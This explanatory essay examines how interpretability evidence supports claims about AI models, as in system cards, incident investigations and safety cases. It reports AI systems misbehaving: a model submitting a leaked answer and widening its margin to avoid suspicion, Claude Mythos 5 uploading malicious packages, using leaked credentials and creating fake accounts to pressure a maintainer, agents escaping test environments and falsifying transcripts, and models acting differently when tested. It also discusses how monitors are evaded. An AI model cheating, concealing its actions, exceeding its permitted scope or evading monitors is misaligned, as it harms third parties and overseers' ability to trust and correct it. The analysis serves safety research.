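Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a model and what they found. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic examined misbehaviour by earlier versions of that model. In one case, a version made too broad a database query and saw forbidden answers. It submitted the leaked value but widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. According to the notes, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and the output of a tool that puts activations into words described a strategy of cheating while keeping "plausible deniability".

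These readings support the suspicion that the wide margin was deliberate, which its size alone could not show. However, the two tools do not provide independent evidence, because both read the model's activations. The labels also need a baseline, because a feature labeled as avoiding suspicion might be active whenever a model processes text about cheating. A useful baseline would be versions of the model that were given the same leaked answer and reported it.

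Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals. The active features fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that hid its cheating for some further purpose. Neither of the two behaviours in the notes appeared in the final version.

### Incident investigations

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

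In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Mythos 5's written reasoning had repeatedly described them that way. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements.

Most of the evidence for the revised account came from experiments on the model's behaviour. Investigators edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and reran it from chosen points in the transcript. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed separate copies of the model the outputs of its commands without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise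 that the system was real, which suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way during the original run.

Interpretability had a smaller role. Anthropic reports that it "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted. It also weakly suggested that another model involved in the incidents had rationalised what it saw in order to continue the task. The cautious wording seems right, given how hard it is to show that an internal state is a belief. The main findings about Mythos 5 would stand without the interpretability evidence, because the rerun experiments show that the model's actions depended little on whether the evidence it saw pointed to a simulation.

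The same assessment gives a practical reason to want better internal monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to rule out any risk to real systems. A monitor that reads activations might have avoided this mistake, but the case doesn't show that it would have. The cyber classifiers that Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5, which are another kind of safeguard, would have blocked all three incidents it investigated in depth.

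Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's own investigation (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

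Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. The same difficulty arose in Anthropic's September assessment. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

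The Sonnet 4.5 experiment addressed this kind of question. If subtracting a well-tested direction for awareness made the newer models behave like Mythos 5, awareness would be the more likely explanation. If the models stopped treating the environment as a test but their behaviour didn't change, better training would be more likely.

Investigators cannot always collect internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report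 or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not run the main model again, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Investigators can therefore examine a model's internals after such an incident only if the developer has kept the model available or recorded its activations at the time.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The incident reports do not show how much interpretability adds to simpler methods, because they combine several kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two more directly. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concludes that it learned little from this measure, because nobody knew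 what a smaller but non-zero error implied about a tool's usefulness.

Researchers learned more about autoencoders by using them for practical tasks. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it can pick up any accidental pattern in its training examples. A sparse probe uses only a few of an autoencoder's features. If those features stand for real concepts, the sparse probe should pick up fewer accidental patterns and work better on unfamiliar kinds of input. This prediction mostly failed. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

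The comparison with ordinary probes was essential because a sparse probe that performed well on its own would have looked like a success for autoencoders, even though a simpler method could have done at least as well. Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described, is a plausible explanation for the result, because a probe built from a few general features would miss the cases that more specific features had absorbed.

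Despite DeepMind's result, sparse autoencoders can still be useful because they can turn up things nobody was looking for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite features that distinguish people and things a model knows facts about from those it does not, and the discovery of a planted goal in a blind audit. They decided to give autoencoders less priority because the method's usefulness did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

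### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team extended this lesson to interpretability as a whole. It gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. They try simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes first, and develop new ones only when those fail. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the goal was to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

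The team gives both practical and scientific reasons. Models now behave in ways that matter for safety, so researchers have more to test their tools on. But most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. Autoencoders still make substantial errors, and ablations are hard to interpret because components compensate for one another. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

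Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift from a long-term programme of fully understanding networks towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing some basic science.

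One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the recent incidents, since investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers therefore need internal evidence more than before, but this greater need does not make the available evidence more reliable.

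Not everyone accepts that full understanding is out of reach. Cammarata argues that neurons are far more readable than researchers had believed, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, DeepMind's disappointing results may reflect the weaknesses of autoencoders more than the prospects for understanding networks. Readable neurons would still have to pass practical tests, and so far Shone and Dunlap have found them generally less accurate than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

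### Usefulness as a standard

The best argument for judging findings by their usefulness is that researchers easily fool themselves. They can miss a mistake for years when a finding has a plausible label or a high faithfulness score, but a failed prediction on a new task is hard to ignore. Judging by usefulness also lets researchers compare interpretability fairly with simpler methods. For example, a developer deciding how to monitor a model needs to know whether reading its activations catches anything that reading its output would miss.

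A useful finding can provide understanding as well as control. Nanda, Engels and colleagues count making a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. A researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Realists about representations can accept this standard as readily as instrumentalists can.

The obvious danger is that success on the proxy may not mean success on the goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a test set involve such a thought, so the detector catches 95 per cent of them. If only 20 of every 100 lies in real use involve one, its success rate there falls to 20 per cent. More tests of the original kind would not reveal this drop. The team recommends asking regularly how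 a proxy could diverge from the goal, and testing on different kinds of input. That helps with differences that researchers can anticipate, but future models may conceal things in ways that no current model does.

Training a model against an internal monitor can also make the monitor useless, because the model may keep the monitored behaviour and change only the activations that the monitor reads.

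A method can also succeed in practice without explaining the mechanism. Joad and colleagues steered models towards refusal, and Hase and colleagues edited facts in models. Both interventions worked, but neither showed how the model normally produces the behaviour. This matters more when conditions change, because someone who doesn't know why a method works can't judge whether the reason still applies and has to test it again.

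Another objection is that if researchers keep only the interpretability tools that outperform simpler methods today, they may abandon work that would have led to deeper understanding later. These tools often require substantial resources, and early versions may perform worse than a simple prompt or probe. Major discoveries in other sciences often had uses that nobody could have predicted. The DeepMind team replies that long-term progress usually involves intermediate steps that researchers can test, and it allows for time-limited exploration. It also describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

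The history of science gives a field good reason to support some research without immediate uses, but it doesn't justify accepting an explanation that has yet to predict anything. Anthropic and DeepMind may also be right to focus on urgent problems, even if solving them reveals little about how models work.

### Claims that practical success supports

Practical success best supports comparative claims. If a monitor that reads activations catches incidents that a monitor of written reasoning misses, at the same rate of false alarms, a developer can claim that adding it improves detection on cases like those. This claim requires no theory of what the activations represent. It applies only to the models, inputs and training methods tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test for a new model.

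Success can also support a claim that a particular problem is present. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gave Anthropic reason to distrust its tests, and a feature that is active during suspicious behaviour can help an investigator decide where to look next. Such a claim is much stronger when a different kind of evidence supports it, such as the rerun experiments on Mythos 5.

A successful repair shows that an unwanted behaviour has become rarer on inputs like those tested. To claim that the cause is gone, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour does not return under new prompts or further training. The successful prediction of "Sacramento" was good evidence for the step through Texas because few other accounts of the model would have led anyone to expect that answer.

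Practical success does little to support a claim that a model lacks a particular problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A monitor with a good record may have been tested only on problems that people already knew about. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tested it on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the attack through PyPI.

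## Published evidence standards and the demands of a safety case

Audits can miss misbehaviour this severe, but developers still have to decide what to claim about a model before releasing it, and regulators and customers have to decide whether to believe them. Several groups have proposed standards for the evidence behind interpretability claims. One group measured how far published claims go beyond their evidence before proposing its standard.

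### How strongly researchers word their findings

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once by its method and once by its wording. A linear probe counts as association and activation patching as intervention. They classified the wording mainly by its verbs, so "predicts" counts as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" as counterfactual. If a paper trains a linear probe and concludes that the model "encodes" tense, the claim's wording is therefore two rungs above its method.

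Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims under human supervision. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 matched their method, 76 went one rung beyond it and 23 went two rungs beyond it, so 53.5 per cent claimed more than their method supported. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, which suggests lack of space does not explain the strong wording. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, at 35 per cent.

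These figures depend heavily on the rater. When seven language models rated the same claims from the same instructions, the share in which they found gaps ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in 41.9 per cent this time. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, the models scored 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven models gave the same wording rating to only about a third of the claims. The models were also trained on similar texts, so even their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

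The survey's treatment of "encodes" is also open to question. The same paper's checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A researcher could follow the checklist, report a probing result in those words, and still have a gap of two rungs under the survey's rules. To test how much such conventions matter, Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", as in "the circuit", and the overall rate fell to 47 per cent.

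Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its wording went beyond its method, but several groups had replicated its results. The survey also did not sample papers at random. The rate is better evidence that someone outside the field, such as a regulator reading an abstract, cannot judge the strength of the evidence from the wording.

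### Stating what an experiment measured

The remedy that Joshi and colleagues propose is to state three things: the quantity the experiment estimates, the interventions it uses, and the equivalence class of explanations it cannot tell apart. A steering experiment on refusal might report them like this:

- **Quantity:** the rise in the share of 200 requests that the model refuses.
- **Interventions:** adding a direction to the activations at one layer, at three stated strengths.
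- **Equivalence class:** all directions that would produce the same rise.

The last item matters because Joad and colleagues found that adding almost any of their eleven directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. The experiment would support the claim that this direction can make the model refuse, but not that it is the model's refusal direction.

How small the equivalence class has to be depends on the use. Classifying requests as harmful or harmless requires knowing the activations only up to a linear transformation that keeps the two groups separable. Steering requires finding the group of dimensions that holds the concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual dimensions. Evidence that is sufficient for a monitor may therefore be too weak to support an edit.

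Under the checklist, researchers also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the settings they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. A probing result described as one would meet the standard, but a claim to have found "the" mechanism would not if the only evidence is that patching one set of components changed the output. Researchers can satisfy the checklist by collecting better evidence or by making a weaker claim. Weakening the claim lets them report their results honestly, but it does not help a developer whose decision depends on the stronger claim.

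### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method on five dimensions and report all of the results, including unfavourable ones:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to components matches the measured effect of changing them.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases.
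- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people who have the explanation can predict or repair the model better than people who don't.

They define causal validity by three formulas. M is a measure of performance, averaged over inputs for the target behaviour, and S is the set of components under study:

necessity = 1 − (M with S replaced) ÷ (M for the whole model)

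sufficiency = (M with everything except S replaced) ÷ (M for the whole model)

specificity = |effect of S on the target behaviour| ÷ sum of |effects of S| on the target and control behaviours

The effect of S is the average fall in M when researchers replace S. For the indirect object circuit, M is the logit difference. The whole circuit scores 87 per cent, so its sufficiency is 0.87. Ablating the name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5 per cent, which gives them a necessity of 0.05.

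The name mover heads also complicate tests of attribution faithfulness. A method that gave them high importance would correctly reflect their role in a normal run, but it would score badly because other heads compensate when researchers ablate the name movers.

Specificity depends on the choice of control behaviours. Suppose replacing a head lowers the target score by 2 and three control scores by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The head's specificity is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. If the researchers add ten more controls whose scores each fall by 0.1, the specificity drops to 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57, although the head hasn't changed. Specificity scores are comparable only if researchers use the same controls and measure them on the same scale.

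The measure of human interpretability comes closest to testing understanding. If people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs 55 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't help people predict the model's behaviour would show no improvement. Such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may be useless to a regulator.

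By these standards, neither a list of well-labelled features without interventions nor a circuit that appears under only one random seed would be enough. But there is no set threshold for passing. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and concede that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

### Choosing between explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* addresses the separate problem of choosing between two explanations of the same behaviour. It draws on several philosophical accounts of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Any explanation of a network must be falsifiable and must trace a chain of causes. Among explanations that do both, the most important other virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

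Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed. For example, testing a model on new prompts could show whether a search for certain words or a judgement of harm better explains its refusals.

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score:

score = log(probability it gives to the observed data) − complexity

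Suppose the word-based explanation gives a surprising refusal a probability of 1/8. Adding an exception could raise that probability to 1, a gain of 3 bits. If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the score falls by 17, so the exception is just a patch. If the same exception accounts for ten such refusals, the gain is 30 bits and the score rises by 10, so the revised explanation is better.

An explanation would do poorly on these virtues if researchers kept adding exceptions to save it, or if it merely listed what each component does on the tested inputs. However, the better of two explanations may still be poor. Simplicity is also hard to judge, because the explanation with fewer parts may have the longer description.

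### Review after publication

Lan and colleagues argue that peer review happens too early, because replications and criticisms continue after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and objections, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines modeled on those in biology, medicine and software engineering.

To avoid familiar mistakes, researchers should run a method on random baselines and confirm that its results get worse. They should also test an explanation on inputs from outside the original dataset, report failures, and follow up a probe with an intervention. Those who use activation patching should try several sets of prompts. Anyone who claims that a feature represents a concept should check how often the concept occurs without activating the feature, since a more specific feature may activate instead in some cases.

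Lan and colleagues also want a record of which claims depend on which assumptions. If many papers had taken high description scores as evidence of learned features, for example, Heap and colleagues' results on random networks would have triggered a warning on all of them. Such a record is especially useful for safety claims, because a developer may rely on a finding for years. But the platform is still a proposal and depends on researchers volunteering to check one another's work. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on the platform until it has been tested, and that passing its guidelines would not prove a study correct.

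None of these four proposals sets a general numerical threshold. Mahale's filing rule does, but only for agreement among analysts. None of the four requires the separate top-down test that mutual manipulability calls for, either. Barez and colleagues come closest by recommending that researchers swap activations between inputs that produce different behaviours. If a swap changes the output, the component must have had different activations on the two inputs, which is much of what a top-down test would show. A change in output after ablation or steering doesn't show that difference.

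### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the model failed tests that were easier than a real attack, despite having every chance to succeed. The paper lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven types, alongside others such as empirical tests and expert judgement.

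In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted safety arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. They saw a use for interpretability in two of these. In a control argument, a monitor would read the model's activations and stop the model if it reasoned about something like building a weapon. In a trustworthiness argument, researchers would show that the model never does the reasoning it would need to fake good behaviour. Later in 2024, Anthropic published its own sketches of safety case components, one of which relied on interpretability.

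Clymer and colleagues thought an internal argument could be strong in principle, but rated its practicality as weak to moderate. A model might reason about a weapon indirectly without triggering the monitor, and the tools might miss important details. They suggest training the model to evade the monitor to see whether it can. They also suggest finding a variable for the model's "belief about whether it is safe to misbehave" and increasing it. If the model then behaves badly, its earlier good behaviour was probably faked. Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This kind of test is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out, since good behaviour could mean that the researchers had found the wrong variable.

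### Criticism from safety engineers

By 2026, specialists in aircraft, nuclear and other safety-critical systems were objecting to how AI researchers had adopted their safety case method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published template that supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. Developers may be tempted to do the same with interpretability findings, for example by citing "our deception probe found nothing" as support for "the model does not deceive" without explaining why the probe would have found deception if it were there.

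They also object that most AI safety cases begin after training ends. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the aircraft passed their tests. The comparison is limited because nobody designs the computation a network learns, but training decisions do affect how reliable internal evidence is. For example, a developer who has trained a model against a monitor has less reason to trust that monitor afterwards, and a safety case written only at release might not mention that training.

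The headline claim in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro was broader than its argument supported. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument covered only one route to harm in one internal setting. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes. Joshi and colleagues' survey looked for the same kind of gap in research papers, but here a deployment decision could depend on the claim.

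### Simplifications that are true enough

Every explanation of a network simplifies it, so a safety case cannot require explanations to be literally true in every detail. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask whether each simplification is "true enough" for the decision at hand. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood, a deliberate inaccuracy that aids understanding. An analyst who suspects a felicitous falsehood must decide whether it is harmless, just a useful working assumption, or a reason to doubt the case.

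"This dictionary lists the concepts the model uses" is a simplification of this kind. Leask and colleagues' results show that it is false, but it may still be accurate enough for an investigator deciding which transcripts to read first, because a missing feature only means a missed lead. It is not accurate enough to support the conclusion that the model has no concept of deceiving its users.

The decision-maker also has to keep a register of what they do not understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. They may not need to know how a probe works if its error rate on relevant cases is well established. But if the safety case depends on the probe responding to deception rather than to something that accompanies it, and the decision-maker cannot explain why it does, they have to resolve that gap, hand it to someone they have good reason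 to trust, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

A small team tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a Gemini coding agent. The team found that it could not rely on DeepMind's argument, partly because the argument depended on oversight inside Google that would not come with the model. It added new controls to the design and changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in developing the controls and collecting evidence. This was sensible, but there was no evidence for the controls yet. The team also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone. Whether a simplification is "true enough" remains a matter of judgement, so two careful reviewers could disagree about it.

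### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation, which is less than a safety case. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, providers must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and how they tested it. They must also assess which technical measures would help the organisations that use the system to interpret its outputs. Providers of general-purpose models must document details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, and the training process and data. For models with systemic risk, they must add their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing.

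A provider could supply all of this without explaining how the trained network reaches its answers. The Act lists "general logic" under the design specifications, and a network's learned algorithm is not part of its design. An interpretability finding could strengthen the documentation, for example by supporting a statement about a model's limitations. The Act's lists do not specify how strong the evidence for such a finding would have to be.

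### A claim that a model cannot deceive its overseers

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers. Its interpretability team has trained 50 copies of the model to deceive in various ways, and its probes and feature searches caught 40 of them. The same tools found nothing in the model it wants to release. In a safety case, the claim would depend on at least five others:

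1. The definition of deception covers every kind that matters, including misleading people without lying.
2. The tools would have detected any such mechanism, whatever its form.
3. The search covered every situation in which the mechanism might become active.
4. The search found nothing.
5. Further training, new tools or a longer memory will not produce such a mechanism later.

The team's results establish only the fourth. The standards would require more, but they would not close the remaining gaps:

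| Standard | What it would require | What would remain unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | State the quantity measured and the mechanisms the tools cannot distinguish from honesty | Whether the model has one of those mechanisms |
| Barez and colleagues | Test the tools on the planted mechanisms, repeat the search with other settings, and report what the features leave out | Whether unplanted deception works in the same way |
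| *Evaluating Explanations* | Say what finding would refute the claim, and test it on new data | Whether the claim survived because it is true or because the search was weak |
| Lan and colleagues | Publish failures and baselines, and let others attack the claim | Mechanisms that no reviewer thinks of |
| Barrett and colleagues | List simplifications, such as treating planted deception as typical, and defend each as true enough | Whether planted deception is in fact typical |

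The formulas for necessity, sufficiency and specificity cannot directly test a developer's claim that a model lacks a mechanism, because they require a set of components to replace. The team can use them only to show that its tools work on mechanisms it already knows about.

A calculation shows how much the audit is worth. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a deceptive mechanism, and d the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

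p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent and d is 80 per cent, the detection rate on the planted copies, a clean audit lowers the probability of a deceptive mechanism to about 2.2 per cent. If the audit would catch only 30 per cent of mechanisms that arose by accident, the probability is still about 7.2 per cent. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. To make a deceptive mechanism that unlikely, the audit would have to detect about 99.1 per cent of such mechanisms, and the developer would have to demonstrate this for kinds of deception that nobody planted.

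The developer could defend a narrower claim. If auditors draw 300 conversations at random from the model's intended use and a tool finds deception in none of them, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool would flag fewer than 1 per cent of such conversations. This claim applies only to that tool and that kind of use, and it does not cover deception the tool cannot detect. But a regulator can check it, and a decision-maker can use the figure.

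### A claim about one incident

A claim that a known mechanism caused a particular incident is much easier to support. Suppose a model sees a leaked answer during a test, submits it, and widens its margin of error, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did. Investigators suspect that a small group of features that became active when the model read the leak caused this behavior. They rerun the model 100 times from that point in the saved transcript, since its choice of tokens is partly random. It widens the margin in 90 runs.

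They then give the suspected features the values they had in a matched run where the model openly reported the leak. With this change, the model widens the margin in only 15 runs, compared with 88 when they make an equally large change to unrelated features. By Barez and colleagues' formula, the necessity of the suspected features is 1 − 15/90, or 0.83. Because the new values come from a real run, the experiment also avoids activations that the model would never produce. If the developer saved the random numbers behind the original token choices, investigators could replay the incident with only the features changed to test what the model would have done.

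Because this is a claim of presence, the investigators do not have to search the rest of the network. They would still need more evidence to say that the features represent avoiding suspicion, since features representing caution about errors could produce the same results. They also could not assume that the same features caused other incidents.

### Which standards suit which claims

The deception claim and the incident claim differ mainly in what would count against them. For a claim of presence, the best of these tests is a swap of activations between matched inputs, with control swaps for comparison. For a claim of prediction, it is success on new inputs, preferably ones that somebody other than the developer has chosen. A claim of absence needs a measured detection rate for every relevant kind of mechanism, which none of the standards can supply:

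| Standard | Presence | Absence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Good at limiting the claim to what the experiment showed | Exposes the gap but cannot fill it | Makes the limits explicit but does not test beyond them |
| Barez and colleagues | The most useful tests, especially swaps | Weak, because the causal formulas need a named component | Good if people predict new behaviour better with the explanation |
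| *Evaluating Explanations* | Helps to choose between rival mechanisms | Weak, because a simple denial can survive a poor search | Good, because fruitfulness depends on new data |
| Lan and colleagues | Useful as a minimum check | Can refute a claim but not establish it | Useful if reviewers look for inputs that break the explanation |
| Barrett and colleagues | Shows whether the evidence is good enough for the decision | Good at showing why a claim should be narrower | Good at checking whether test conditions match the intended use |

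A developer who cannot show that a model lacks a deceptive mechanism may still be able to make a control argument. In this argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, the developer assumes that the model will look for the best available way to cause harm, and shows that the safeguards would stop it. An internal monitor that misses some deception can still contribute to the argument if the developer has tested it against a model trying to evade detection and has other safeguards for the cases it misses.
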